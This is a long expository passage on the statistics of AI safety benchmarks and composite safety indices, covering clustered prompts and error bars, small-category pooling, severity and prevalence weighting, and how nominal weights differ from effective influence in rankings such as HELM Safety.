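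Some published grades are based on samples too small to verify that a system meets the threshold. The best category grade in MLCommons v0.5 requires a violation rate of 0.1% or less. The suicide and self-harm category has 1,810 prompts, and even if all were independent and none produced a violation, the result couldn't rule out a true rate of 0.17%.

### Prompts that share a source

The 43,090 prompts in v0.5 are also far from independent, because Vidgen and colleagues built them all from 725 sentence fragments and 32 templates. A model that goes along with one wording of a remark will probably go along with others, so the tenth prompt from a fragment adds less information than the first. The effective sample size is the number of independent prompts that would give the same precision. Survey statisticians calculate it as:

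n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here m is the number of prompts per fragment, and ρ (the intraclass correlation) is the share of the variation in results that lies between fragments. Every prompt counts in full if ρ is 0, while each fragment counts as a single prompt if ρ is 1.

*How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) estimates ρ at about 0.74 for GSM-Symbolic, which has many variants of each school maths problem, and about 0.04 for SWE-bench Verified, whose programming tasks come from 12 code repositories. Hate prompts that differ only in the group they name seem closer to the maths problems. But both benchmarks are tests of ability, and the right value for safety prompts could be quite different, so the table applies both values to v0.5.

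| Category | Prompts | Fragments | n_eff if ρ = 0.04 | n_eff if ρ = 0.74 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | 27,250 | 100 | 2,300 | 135 |
| Violent crimes | 5,110 | 105 | 1,760 | 141 |
| Child sexual exploitation | 2,050 | 100 | 1,150 | 133 |
| Suicide and self-harm | 1,810 | 90 | 1,030 | 120 |

Hate has 15 times as many prompts as suicide and self-harm, but its effective sample is only 2.2 times as large in one case and 1.1 times in the other. The formula assumes that all fragments in a category produce the same number of prompts, but 65 of the hate fragments produced 97% of the hate prompts, so the true effective sample for hate would be even smaller in both cases. The number of hate prompts is therefore a weak reason to trust the hate rate more than the others, or to prefer a micro average for its precision.

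Qiu also measured how ignoring shared sources affects error bars. He repeatedly drew sets of 100 maths problems for one small model. The score's standard deviation was 2.7 points when the problems came from 100 different templates and 9.2 points when they came from 10 templates with 10 variants each. Ordinary 95% intervals were about the same width in both cases, and for the 10-template sets they contained the true score only 51% of the time.

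The standard correction is the clustered standard error, where a cluster is a group of prompts with a common source. Miller's formula can be written approximately as:

SE_clustered = (1 / n) × √( Σ_g ( Σ_i (s_i − s̄) )² )

For each cluster g, the inner sum adds the differences between each score s_i and the overall mean s̄. If the prompts in a cluster tend to fail together, these differences mostly have the same sign and the squared sum is large, whereas unrelated scores produce differences that mostly cancel. For a macro average over k categories, evaluators can calculate the clustered standard error SE_c within each category and combine the results as (1/k) × √(Σ SE_c²), provided that no cluster spans two categories.

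Miller compared clustered and ordinary standard errors on results from Anthropic models. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the clustered error was 3.05 times the ordinary one, so the questions gave about as much precision as 1,030 independent ones. The ratio was 1.88 on a maths test that translates the same questions into several languages, and 1.10 on another reading test, so the number of questions per source is not enough to predict the correction. *evalci* (2026) presents a Python library for these calculations because, according to the paper, evaluators lacked a standard implementation of the statistics, which are decades old.

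Clustered standard errors need a fair number of clusters to work. In simulations by Bowyer and colleagues, clustered errors also gave intervals that were too narrow when data were scarce, and only a Bayesian model of the clusters had the right coverage at every sample size. Qiu found that resampling whole templates, a closely related method, gave 85% coverage with 10 templates. He instead estimates ρ from earlier evaluations and multiplies the ordinary standard error by √(1 + (m − 1)ρ), which restored coverage to 93–98% on the concentrated maths sets. Operators of a safety leaderboard could estimate ρ from the results of models already tested, though it varies from model to model.

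Shared sources aren't always labelled. In *Examining the robustness of LLM evaluation to the distributional assumptions of benchmarks* (2024), Ailem, Marazopoulou and colleagues looked for hidden links between prompts in four ability benchmarks. They shuffled each model's results across prompts, which keeps its overall score but breaks any pattern across prompts. The real results showed more structure than the shuffled ones. Similar wording explained this in only one benchmark, a news summarisation task. In another, models failed linked prompts for similar reasons, such as an inability to do arithmetic. A safety test could likewise contain many differently worded prompts that all exploit one weakness. But the shuffling test would also detect differences in difficulty between prompts, which don't make an ordinary standard error wrong, so it gives evidence of structure but doesn't measure how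 much to widen the error bars.

### Remedies and what they cost

Equal prompt counts, as in AILuminate v1.0, are the simplest remedy. If the invented test had 500 hate and 500 weapons prompts instead of 900 and 100, the standard error of A's macro average would fall from 1.52 points to 0.74 with the same total. Deleting hate prompts until both categories had 100 would also equalise the counts, but it would raise the standard error to 1.66. The gain comes from adding prompts to the small category, which can be expensive. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the UK AI Security Institute, notes that a single task in some tests of AI agents can cost hundreds of dollars to run. Categories also need equal numbers of distinct sources, not just of prompts. Qiu estimates that going from 5 to 10 variants of each maths template would lower the standard deviation by only about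 2%.

A minimum category size is more flexible, and evaluators can derive it from the failure rate they want to rule out. By the 3/n rule, ruling out a rate of 1% takes about 300 independent prompts without a failure, and ruling out 0.1% takes about 3,000. Comparing models takes more prompts. An evaluator needs about 2,300 in the category for an 80% chance of detecting the difference between failure rates of 1% and 2%, if the two models' failures are unrelated. A category that falls short is hard to handle, because dropping it reduces its weight to zero and merging it with a larger one can hide its failures. Categories that need scarce experts to write the prompts are the most likely to fall short, and they may cover some of the worst harms.

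Partial pooling keeps small categories but adjusts their scores. A statistical model treats the categories as related and moves each measured rate towards the average of all of them, with the noisiest rates moving furthest. *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (2024) gives the basic formula, which in the notation used here is:

adjusted rate = μ + B_c × (s_c − μ), where B_c = τ² / (τ² + σ_c²)

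μ is the average rate, τ² is the variance of the true rates between categories, and σ_c² is the sampling variance of category c. A well-measured category has a B_c near 1 and barely moves. *Statistical comparison of classifiers through Bayesian hierarchical modelling* (2016) contains a proof that the adjustment lowers the squared error on average. Luettgau and colleagues recommend models of this kind for evaluations with uneven samples, including those with fewer than 20 results per group, where they say conventional methods typically fail.

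However, estimates can improve on average and still be far off in one category, and in safety testing that category may be the one that matters. Suppose a model's average failure rate across categories is 2%, the true category rates have a standard deviation of 1 point, and the model fails on 10 of 100 weapons prompts. The sampling error for weapons is 3 points, so B_c is 1 / (1 + 9), or 0.1, and the adjusted rate is 2.8%. Yet if the true rate were 2%, the chance of 10 or more failures in 100 independent prompts would be about 1 in 30,000. Longjohn and colleagues use a beta-binomial model, which is designed for counts. It would give 4.7% from the same assumptions, which still removes two thirds of the gap between the observed weapons rate and the average. Both methods rely on the assumption that the other categories are a good guide to this one, which is doubtful if a developer has trained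 a model carefully to refuse hateful requests but neglected weapons.

A pooled model's starting assumptions, or prior, can also decide the result. Longjohn and colleagues simulated two models, A and B, on tasks with 200, 10,000 and 20,000 questions. The models were equally good on the two large tasks, but B was truly better on the small one, at 52.5% against 50%. Noise from the 200 questions hid this difference in the unweighted average, and a conventional 95% interval included zero. A pooled model correctly favoured B. But its prior was worth about 4,000 questions per task and already put A at 50% and B at 52.5%, so the example mainly shows the effect of a strong prior that happens to be right. Evaluators who use partial pooling for the overall score can still check each category's raw count against a limit set in advance, so that 10 weapons failures in 100 prompts lead to an investigation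 whatever the adjusted rate is.

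## Equal weights for harms of very different severity

Even with plenty of prompts in every category, evaluators still have to decide how much each kind of failure matters, and they express that decision through weights. Suppose a model's violation rate rises by x in category i. For its weighted mean, S = Σ w_c × s_c, to stay the same, its rate in category j must fall by:

(w_i / w_j) × x

The ratio of two weights determines how much one harm rate must fall to offset a rise in another. If w_i is three times w_j, the rate of harm j must fall by 3 percentage points to offset a 1-point rise in the rate of harm i. With equal weights, a 1-point fall in either rate offsets a 1-point rise in the other, however much the harms differ in severity.

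AILuminate v1.0 has 1,000 prompts in each of its 12 categories, so one unsafe response adds 1/12,000 to the overall violation rate, whether it helps someone exploit a child or gives reckless financial advice. If a developer fixed one failure on financial advice and introduced one on child sexual exploitation, the overall score would not change, even though hardly anyone would consider the two versions equally safe.

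These failures differ in severity, meaning how much harm a failure would do if it had real consequences. Severity also varies within a category. AILuminate's specialised advice category covers both health and finance, and bad medical advice can kill, so giving each category its own weight would solve only part of the problem.

Exchange rates also depend on normalisation, as Decancq and Lugo showed in *Setting Weights in Multidimensional Indices of Well-being and Deprivation* (2008). In one example, Ann has a life expectancy of 90 years and an income of $1,000, while Bob has 50 years and $2,000. An index divides each figure by the population's median and gives each result a weight of 0.5. If the medians are 80 years and $2,500, Ann scores 0.76 and Bob 0.71. If other people become poorer and sicker, so that the medians fall to 60 years and $1,000, Ann scores 1.25 and Bob 1.42. The weights are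 the same in both cases, but a year of life is worth about $31 of income in the first and $17 in the second.

In MLCommons v0.5, the reference violation rate for sex-related crimes was ten times the rate for indiscriminate weapons. If an evaluator divided each violation rate by its reference and took an unweighted average of the results, one percentage point on weapons would count as much as ten on sex-related crimes. That ratio might be reasonable, but it would depend on how often the reference models failed rather than on how much harm the failures could cause.

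### How many benchmarks grade severity

Most safety benchmarks do not record severity. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 of them in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*. They searched major machine learning, language processing and fairness conferences and a preprint library for papers with "benchmark" and a safety-related term in the title or abstract, then filtered the results by hand. They coded the benchmarks in batches and stopped finding new patterns after 160, but continued to 210 to make sure.

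Of the 210 benchmarks, 166 (79%) use pass-fail rates as their main or only measure. Only 36 distinguish levels of severity, and 14 of those give a principled reason for the levels, such as earlier research, an industry standard or a company's usage policy. The other 22 rely on their authors' judgement or on labels from a language model, or give no reason.

These shares describe the sample and may not hold for the whole field. Stopping when no new patterns appear is a good way to find which practices exist, but it doesn't measure how common each one is. The sample is also broad enough to include benchmarks on fairness, privacy and robustness, and in some of these the failures may all be about equally bad. Still, 14 out of 210 is so few that a narrower sample would have to be very different to change the conclusion.

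Grading failures by severity also doesn't establish how much worse one is than another. A scale from 1 to 5 puts failures in order, but a 5 could be five times as bad as a 1 or a million times as bad. Averaging the grades assumes it is five times as bad. Yu and colleagues recommend that builders say whether their levels are equal steps, follow a power law or mark catastrophic thresholds. They point to established models such as the Abbreviated Injury Scale, which doctors use for trauma patients, and the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which rates security flaws in software.

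### Weighting by how common a harm is

Safety engineers usually define risk by likelihood as well as severity. A benchmark's failure rate covers only part of likelihood, because it leaves out how often users make the requests in question. Yu and colleagues add this with a simple product:

calibrated frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × prevalence

The refusal rates for 20 models come from AIR-Bench 2024, and the prevalence figures come from WildChat, a collection of about a million real exchanges with chatbots. The table shows three of the models. Its last row is the sum of the calibrated frequencies of the four categories, which gives the share of all queries that would be harmful and get an answer.

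| Category | Prevalence | Claude 3 Sonnet | Claude 3 Opus | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 0.05% | 100% refused | 97.8% | 90.0% |
| Hate and toxicity | 0.14% | 93.3% | 91.0% | 82.2% |
| Sexual content | 5.93% | 82.6% | 68.8% | 80.2% |
| Violence and extremism | 0.79% | 84.7% | 82.8% | 79.3% |
| Refusal rate on the whole benchmark | | 84.7% | 84.4% | 70.9% |
| Total calibrated frequency | | 1.16% | 2.00% | 1.37% |

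Yu and colleagues' figures show a roughly tenfold gap in implied risk between harm categories, but smaller gaps between systems. Claude 3 Sonnet refuses sexual and violent prompts at nearly the same rate, yet its calibrated frequency is 8.5 times higher for sexual content. Claude 3 Sonnet and Claude 3 Opus have almost the same overall refusal rate, and their totals differ by a factor of 1.7. The highest of the 20 totals is only about four times the lowest, so the figures do not support the paper's conclusion that systems with similar benchmark scores can differ tenfold in implied risk.

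The paper also says that this calculation preserves model rankings. It does so within a category, where it multiplies every model's failure rate by the same number, but not for the total. Llama 3 8B refuses far fewer prompts overall than Claude 3 Opus but has a lower total, because it refuses more sexual content, which carries 86% of the combined weight.

Prevalence weights therefore have an exchange rate of their own, and it is extreme. A one-point rise in the failure rate on sexual content counts as much as a 119-point rise on self-harm, which is more than the scale allows. To rank models by expected harm, evaluators would also need h_c, the average harm that one failure in category c does:

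expected harm = Σ p_c × s_c × h_c

Here p_c is the category's prevalence and s_c is the model's failure rate. Equal weights give the same ranking as this formula if prevalence times harm per failure, p_c × h_c, is the same in every category. On the WildChat figures, one failure on self-harm would then have to do 119 times as much harm as one on sexual content. That ratio could be right, since some failures on self-harm could contribute to a death and much sexual content harms nobody. Equal weights may therefore be closer to the truth here than prevalence weights, but only by luck. The prevalence figures are also rough. Yu and colleagues warn of sampling bias in WildChat, and its sexual queries may differ greatly from AIR-Bench's prompts.

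The paper's second example adds severity, using copyright. It multiplies five quantities:

- a failure rate of about 1% on copyright requests that use a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get round a model's safeguards
- the share of real queries that contain a jailbreak, also about 1%
- the share of infringement complaints that become lawsuits, about 1 in 1,000
- about 3 million queries a year on a medium-sized platform
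- a typical damages award of about $32,000

The result is around $10,000 a year. Yu and colleagues give this only as an order-of-magnitude estimate, and most of the uncertainty comes from severity. In their data, awards within two standard deviations of the average on a log scale range from about $345 to $2.9 million, which would put the yearly figure anywhere between $100 and $1 million.

The estimate is also too low because it uses a typical award, while expected loss depends on the ordinary mean, which a few huge awards pull upwards. If the awards follow a lognormal distribution (a bell curve on a log scale), their mean is about 13 times the typical award. Any severity weight based on a typical failure will also be too low when the worst outcomes are rare and enormous, as they are for weapons.

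### NOHARM: 1, 8 and 24

*First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht et al., 2025) grades the severity of harm in medical advice. Its benchmark, NOHARM, has 100 cases based on questions doctors sent to specialists, plus 1,000 variants with different incidental details. Each case has a list of actions a doctor might take, 4,249 in all. Three doctors rated every action from 1 to 9. A model should recommend actions rated 7 or more and should not recommend those rated 3 or less.

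Getting an action wrong is a more severe error the further the action's rating is from the middle of the scale. Recommending an action rated 1, or leaving out one rated 9, is a severe error. Errors are moderate for actions rated 2 or 8 and mild for those rated 3 or 7. A severe error drops to moderate unless all three doctors rated it severe. Mild, moderate and severe errors have weights of 1, 8 and 24.

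The weights are used to calculate an F1 score, which combines precision and recall. Precision is the weighted share of a model's recommendations that the doctors considered appropriate, and recall is the weighted share of the appropriate actions that the model recommended. For example, a case might have eight appropriate actions whose omission would be mild, each with a weight of 1, and one whose omission would be severe, with a weight of 24. A model that recommends the eight but misses the ninth has an unweighted recall of 8/9, or 89%, and a weighted recall of 8 / (8 + 24), or 25%.

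In this benchmark, following an AI system's advice could cause severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases across 24 systems. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions, so a test that only checks whether a response contains something unsafe would miss most of them.

A violation rate does not distinguish mild failures from severe ones, but a score weighted by the same multipliers does. Suppose two models each give 12,000 responses, and an evaluator sorts the failures into mild and severe.

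| Model | Mild failures | Severe failures | Violation rate | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 20 | 1% | 580 |
| B | 20 | 100 | 1% | 2,420 |

Models A and B both fail 120 times, so their unweighted scores are equal, even though 20 of A's failures are severe compared with 100 of B's. If severe failures have a weight of 24 and the others a weight of 1, A's total is 100 + 20 × 24 = 580 and B's is 20 + 100 × 24 = 2,420, more than four times as high.

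Wu and colleagues arrived at 24 by trying a grid of multipliers and looking for a region where the ranking of systems hardly changed from one point on the grid to the next. They then chose the lowest multipliers for which Kendall's tau, a measure of agreement between rankings, reached 0.95. At that level, about 97.5% of all pairs of systems are in the same order in both rankings, if there are no ties. They did not ask doctors how many mild errors are as bad as one severe error.

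A ranking can be stable without being correct. If severe errors had a weight of 1,000, the ranking would depend almost entirely on them, and raising the weight to 1,001 would change nothing. High weights therefore tend to produce stable rankings whether or not they reflect how harmful the errors are. Choosing the lowest weights that give a stable ranking avoids that extreme, but they are still chosen for convenience.

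Readers who prefer slightly different multipliers can still trust NOHARM's ranking, because the grid search tested such changes. But the search compared only neighbouring points, so it doesn't show whether the ranking would hold if a severe error counted as twice as bad as a mild one, or 500 times as bad. The F1 scores also change with the multipliers, even where the ranking doesn't. The severity levels have a firmer basis, since they rest on World Health Organization definitions and three separate ratings. The share of cases with potential for severe harm is therefore easier to defend than the F1 score, because it uses the levels but not the multipliers.

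### SciHazard: a product of three factors

NOHARM's weights depend on the action that a model gets wrong. Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *SciHazard*, score the danger of the question and the danger of the answer separately. They wrote 2,400 hazardous questions across 12 disciplines, from chemistry to law, and gave each response a harm score:

S = H × R × (E + N) / 8

H is the question's hazard level, from 1 to 5, which depends on how strictly regulators control the subject and how malicious the request is. R is 0 if the model refuses and 1 if it answers. E measures how workable the instructions are, and N measures how much they add to what is easy to find publicly. E and N each range from 1 to 4, so the last factor lies between 0.25 and 1.

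Scoring the content of answers can change a ranking based on refusals. Kimi-K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, refused 34.3% of the hazardous questions and GPT-5.4 refused 18.8%, so Kimi-K2.5 looks safer by refusal rate. But its average harm score was worse, at 1.80 against 1.44, because its answers were more workable and added more.

However, the figures don't quite fit the formula. Kimi-K2.5's average ratings were 2.387 for E and 1.889 for N. Even if every question it answered had been at level 5, its average harm score on those questions could not exceed 5 × (2.387 + 1.889) / 8, or 2.67, yet the paper gives 2.75. The averages may cover different sets of responses. GPT-5.4 has lower ratings on both E and N, so the comparison probably still holds, but small differences between models in this table deserve caution.

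The formula also gives surprisingly little extra weight to the most severe harms. Level 5 includes explicit attempts to weaponise the most tightly controlled materials, and level 1 includes questions with a purely defensive purpose. Yet with the same ratings for E and N, five answers at level 1 count as much as one at level 5. A complete answer at level 2 scores 2.0, which is worse than the 1.25 for a useless answer at level 5, but this makes sense because a useless answer does little damage. The five-to-one ratio is harder to accept, and it seems to result simply from numbering the levels 1 to 5.

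Li and colleagues report that their automated scores agree well with those of experts, with a weighted kappa of 0.77 (1 would be perfect agreement). But they calculated the expert scores by putting the experts' ratings of E and N into the same formula. The result therefore supports the automated ratings but is little evidence that the formula combines them correctly. When the experts rated overall harmfulness directly, they agreed with one another much less (0.57 on a standard agreement measure, compared with 0.83 for the formula's scores). Splitting harm into parts helps people rate it consistently, but the formula then determines how the parts trade off, which is the hardest judgement, instead of the experts.

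### Two indices with equal weights

The Center for AI Safety, a US non-profit, publishes a Risk Index that ranks models by their plain average on six tests, on a scale from 0 to 100 where lower is safer. Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #66* introduced it in late 2025, when Claude Opus 4.5 had the best score, 33.6. The six tests measure:

- willingness to answer dual-use questions in virology
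- vulnerability to jailbreaks when a model works as an agent
- overconfidence on difficult academic questions
- readiness to give deliberately false answers under pressure
- deception and scheming in text-based scenarios
- harmful actions in text adventure games

Each test has a weight of 1/6, so a 10-point increase in how often a model helps with dual-use virology questions is offset by a 10-point decrease in its overconfidence on academic ones. These points measure different kinds of things, since overconfidence is the gap between a model's stated confidence and its accuracy. The newsletter gives no reason for treating them as equal.

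The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (Summer 2026) grades companies instead of models. It covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six domains. The existential safety domain covers how well a company is prepared for extreme risks from AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. The information sharing domain includes whether a company publishes its system prompts (the standing instructions it gives a model), whether it signed various voluntary commitments and whether it answered the institute's own survey.

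According to the methodology chapter, indicators within a domain have no fixed weights, and each expert reviewer decides which matter most. The institute averages the reviewers' grades to get each domain score, then averages the six domain scores to get the overall grade. Existential safety, with 4 indicators, and information sharing, with 10, therefore each count for one sixth of the overall grade. Reviewers can account for severity within a domain but cannot change how much each domain counts, so a company that drops a full grade on existential safety and gains one on information sharing keeps the same overall score.

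Equal weighting seems inconsistent with the rest of the chapter, which describes planning for existential risk as a pressing need and singles the domain out for emphasis. The table shows how much the choice matters by raising the weight of existential safety from one sixth to one half and giving the other five domains 10% each. The new scores are ranges because the Future of Life Institute publishes domain results only as letters and appears to round down (2.66 is a C+, although a B- starts at 2.7).

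| Company | Existential safety | Information sharing | Published score | Score with existential safety at one half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | D+ | B+ | 2.66 | 2.12–2.28 |
| OpenAI | D+ | B- | 2.28 | 1.89–2.05 |
| Google DeepMind | D | B- | 2.01 | 1.61–1.73 |
| Meta | F | D+ | 1.32 | 0.79–1.07 |

The order of the top four stays the same, because companies that do well in one domain tend to do well in the others. The grades change more than the order does. Anthropic would fall from a C+ to a C, and no company gets better than a D+ on existential safety alone. Equal weights therefore make the industry look better prepared in this index than it would if the most severe risks counted for more.

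The ranking is fragile lower down, where Z.ai leads Alibaba Cloud by 0.88 to 0.87. Alibaba Cloud has the better grade on governance and accountability, and the two have the same letter grade in every other domain, so a little extra weight on governance would probably swap them.

### The case for equal weights

Builders of these indices could reply that nobody has agreed on better weights. Poverty researchers had this argument in 2010, when the Oxford Poverty and Human Development Initiative launched the Multidimensional Poverty Index. The index gives health, education and living standards a third of the weight each. Child mortality is one of two health indicators, so it counts for 1/6, while each of the six living standards indicators counts for 1/18.

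In *Guest Blog* (2010), Ravallion, then the World Bank's research director, pointed out that the index gave the death of a child the same weight as three living-standards deprivations together: having a dirt floor, cooking with wood, and lacking household goods such as a radio, telephone or bicycle. Each of the three had a weight of 1/18, which adds up to the 1/6 given to a child's death. He compared the index to adding up apples and oranges without knowing their prices. Economists can use prices as weights for market goods, but no theory gives a price for a child's life. Ravallion accepted that governments sometimes have to make such trade-offs, but he wanted the trade-offs made openly, in the context of a particular country and policy, rather than hidden in an index.

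Alkire (2010), in *The co-creator of the UN’s new Multidimensional Poverty Index*, replied the next day that anyone could see the weights, propose others and recalculate the index. She argued that equal weights are easy to understand, that expert opinion supports them and that they at least give every dimension some weight. Following the economist Amartya Sen, she saw open value judgements as a strength because they give the public something to debate. She conceded that the index still needed tests of how much its results depended on the weights.

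Alkire and Ravallion agreed that weights are value judgements, but disagreed about whether publishing the weights is enough to make those judgements visible. Ravallion argued, more convincingly, that it is not. "One third each" sounds harmless, and few readers would work out from it how a child's death is weighed against a dirt floor. The Human Development Index had the same problem when it was still an arithmetic mean with equal weights. According to Decancq and Lugo, it valued an extra year of life at nearly $7,000 in Belgium and about $300 in Côte d'Ivoire, which readers could not have guessed from the weights.

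Decancq and Lugo also reject equal weights as a neutral choice for people who don't know the right ones. Every set of weights implies trade-offs, and there is no special reason to consider equal weights reasonable. They quote a 2006 paper by Chowdhury and Squire that calls equal weighting "obviously convenient but also universally considered to be wrong". Alkire cites the same paper for her claim about expert opinion. The two uses are compatible because Decancq and Lugo object to choosing equal weights to avoid the question of which weights are right, and experts can consider the alternatives and still settle on nearly equal weights.

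Equal weights have a further advantage in AI safety, where developers have a strong interest in the results. If the builder of a composite score can choose any weights, they can pick ones that favour a particular company. Equal weighting limits that freedom but doesn't remove it, since the builder still decides how to divide harms into categories.

Many comparisons don't need an exact exchange rate between mild and severe failures, so the lack of an agreed alternative is a weaker defence of equal weights than it seems. In the example with 12,000 responses, model B is worse than model A for any multiplier above 1, so anyone who thinks severe failures are worse at all must prefer A. A model C with 300 mild and 10 severe failures would have a violation rate of 2.6%, against 1% for A. It would have 200 more mild failures than A and 10 fewer severe ones, so the two would tie if one severe failure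 were as bad as 20 mild ones. An evaluator can publish that ratio and let readers decide whether they think a severe failure is better or worse than 20 mild ones. Most people would not find that hard to decide if the severe failures were on weapons and the mild ones on financial advice.

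## Why a stated weight differs from actual influence

The ratio of two weights sets how much of one harm offsets another, regardless of the models' scores. The ranking also depends on how far apart the models score on each component. If every model scores 1.00 on a test, the test adds the same amount to every total and can't change the order, even with a weight of 50%. A component's effective influence is the share of the variation in composite scores between models that it accounts for, which can differ greatly from its nominal weight.

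For a weighted mean S = Σ w_c × s_c, the variance of S between models splits exactly into one term per component:

Var(S) = Σ w_c × Cov(s_c, S)

Dividing a component's term by Var(S) gives its covariance share. The shares add up to 1, as the weights do. The covariance itself has two parts:

Cov(s_c, S) = w_c × Var(s_c) + Σ w_d × Cov(s_c, s_d), summed over the other components d

The first part is large if models differ a lot on component c, and the second is large if models that do well on c also do well on the other components.

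### HELM Safety's scores for six models

The five benchmarks in HELM Safety each have a nominal weight of 20%. The Future of Life Institute retrieved these scores on 3 November 2025. The models are ordered by the plain mean of their scores, shown in the last column.

| Model | HarmBench | SimpleSafetyTests | BBQ | AnthropicRedTeam | XSTest | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.982 |
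| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.970 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.65 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.914 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.66 | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.906 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.47 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.866 |
| Grok-4 | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.838 |

HarmBench scores run from 0.40 to 0.98, while every score on the other four tests lies between 0.92 and 1.00.

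HarmBench's covariance share is its weight times its covariance with the composite, divided by the composite's variance. The covariance depends on how far each model is from the average HarmBench score, 0.68, and the average composite score, 0.913. Claude Sonnet 4.5 is 0.24 above average on HarmBench and 0.057 above average on the composite, and the product is 0.0138. The products for GPT-5, Grok-4 and R1 are 0.0208, 0.0209 and 0.0098, and those for the other two models are almost zero. The covariance is the average of the six products, 0.0109. HarmBench's weight is 0.2 and the composite's variance is 0.00265, so the share is 0.2 × 0.0109 / 0.00265, or 82%.

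| Benchmark | Nominal weight | Standard deviation between models | Covariance share | Squared correlation with the composite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 20% | 0.213 | 82.2% | 0.99 |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 20% | 0.027 | 8.7% | 0.67 |
| BBQ | 20% | 0.020 | 4.6% | 0.35 |
| AnthropicRedTeam | 20% | 0.015 | 4.0% | 0.49 |
| XSTest | 20% | 0.012 | 0.5% | 0.01 |

HarmBench's variance accounts for 68% of the composite score's variance, and the variances and covariances of the other four benchmarks account for 4%. The remaining 28% comes from the covariance between HarmBench and those four, which the formula splits equally between HarmBench and the group. Ranking the models on HarmBench alone gives the same order as the composite, except that Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick, which have nearly equal scores on both, swap places.

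These shares are specific to these six models. Scores on the other tests would vary more in a pool with weaker models. When Kaiyom and colleagues launched the leaderboard, for example, GPT-4 Turbo models did poorly on BBQ, and Mixtral Instruct did poorly on SimpleSafetyTests and HarmBench. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey of the field, charts newer overall scores of 0.97 for GPT-5.1 and 0.93 for Gemini 3 Pro. It gives only the means, so nobody can calculate new shares from it, but the public responses of 81 models would allow a fuller calculation.

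HarmBench's dominance isn't obviously a fault. A test that every model passes doesn't help a buyer choose between them, so it should have little effect on the ranking. Its weight would still matter if a new model failed it, since a score of 0.50 on SimpleSafetyTests would lower that model's overall score by 0.10. Changing the weights to bring HarmBench's covariance share down to 20% wouldn't be sensible either. Its weight would have to fall from 20% to about 1.6%, and a point on any other benchmark would then count nearly 16 times as much as a point on HarmBench. But it is a mistake to read "20% each" as each benchmark's influence on the ranking. Someone who picks GPT-5 over Grok-4 because of its overall score is relying almost entirely on one of the five benchmarks.

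### The correlation ratio

Covariance shares have two weaknesses as a general measure. They can be negative, when a component runs against the rest, and they capture only straight-line relationships. Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli (2013), in *Ratings and rankings*, proposed using the correlation ratio instead, a measure that the statistician Karl Pearson introduced in 1905:

η²_c = Var(E[S | s_c]) / Var(S)

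E[S | s_c] is the average composite score among countries, universities or models with a given score on component c. An analyst can estimate it by fitting a smooth curve to a plot of the composite against the component. The correlation ratio is the variance of the curve's values divided by the variance of the composite. It runs from 0 to 1 and is the fraction of the composite's variance that would disappear, on average, if component c could be held fixed. When the curve is a straight line, the ratio equals the squared correlation, which is 0.99 for HarmBench. Correlated components overlap, so the ratios can add up to more than 1.

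Paruolo and his co-authors give the example of a dean who rates staff on publications, teaching and administration, with equal weights. If the three are uncorrelated, but publications have a variance of 7 and the others a variance of 1, the ratio is 7/9 for publications and 1/9 for each of the others. (The paper prints 1/63 for these, but the three ratios must add up to 1 when the components are uncorrelated.) If the dean equalises the variances but teaching and administration have a correlation of 0.7, their ratios are 0.66 each and the ratio for publications is 0.23. Publications then have about a third of the influence of teaching, although their weights are still equal.

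The paper applies the measure to six published indices: the 2009 and 2010 versions of the Human Development Index (HDI), two 2008 university rankings, the Index of African Governance and the Sustainable Society Index. The table shows the 2009 HDI, which was still an arithmetic mean, and the university rankings by the Times Higher Education Supplement (THES) and Shanghai Jiao Tong University.

| Index | Component | Nominal weight | Correlation ratio |
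|---|---|---|---|
| HDI 2009 | Life expectancy | 33% | 0.80 |
| | Adult literacy | 22% | 0.78 |
| | Enrolment in education | 11% | 0.81 |
| | GDP per person | 33% | 0.84 |
| THES 2008 | Opinion of academics | 40% | 0.81 |
| | Opinion of employers | 10% | 0.54 |
| | Staff per student | 20% | 0.21 |
| | Citations per staff member | 20% | 0.38 |
| | International staff | 5% | 0.12 |
| | International students | 5% | 0.16 |
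| Shanghai 2008 | Alumni with major prizes | 10% | 0.65 |
| | Staff with major prizes | 20% | 0.72 |
| | Highly cited researchers | 20% | 0.85 |
| | Articles in *Nature* and *Science* | 20% | 0.88 |
| | Articles in citation indexes | 20% | 0.70 |
| | Performance relative to size | 10% | 0.76 |

In the 2009 HDI, enrolment had a third of life expectancy's weight but the same influence. Correlations between the four indicators ranged from 0.70 to 0.81, so each put the 142 countries in much the same order, and Paruolo and colleagues call the weights "little more than cosmetic". The Shanghai ranking has a similar pattern. In the THES ranking, where the indicators were much less correlated, employers' opinions mattered more than their weight suggested and staffing levels mattered less. *Weights and importance in linear aggregation*, a short companion paper by Saltelli, Saisana and Paruolo, rescales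 the ratios to add up to 100%. Employers' opinions then come to 24%, against a weight of 10%, and staff per student to 9%, against a weight of 20%.

When weights are unequal, rescaled correlation ratios would differ from them even in an ideal data set, because the correlation ratio depends on squared weights. If two components are uncorrelated and vary equally, one weighted at 40% has 16 times the influence of one weighted at 10%, not 4 times. The THES result still holds, because the actual ratio between the opinions of academics and employers is only 1.5 to 1. Equal weights, as in HELM Safety, avoid this problem.

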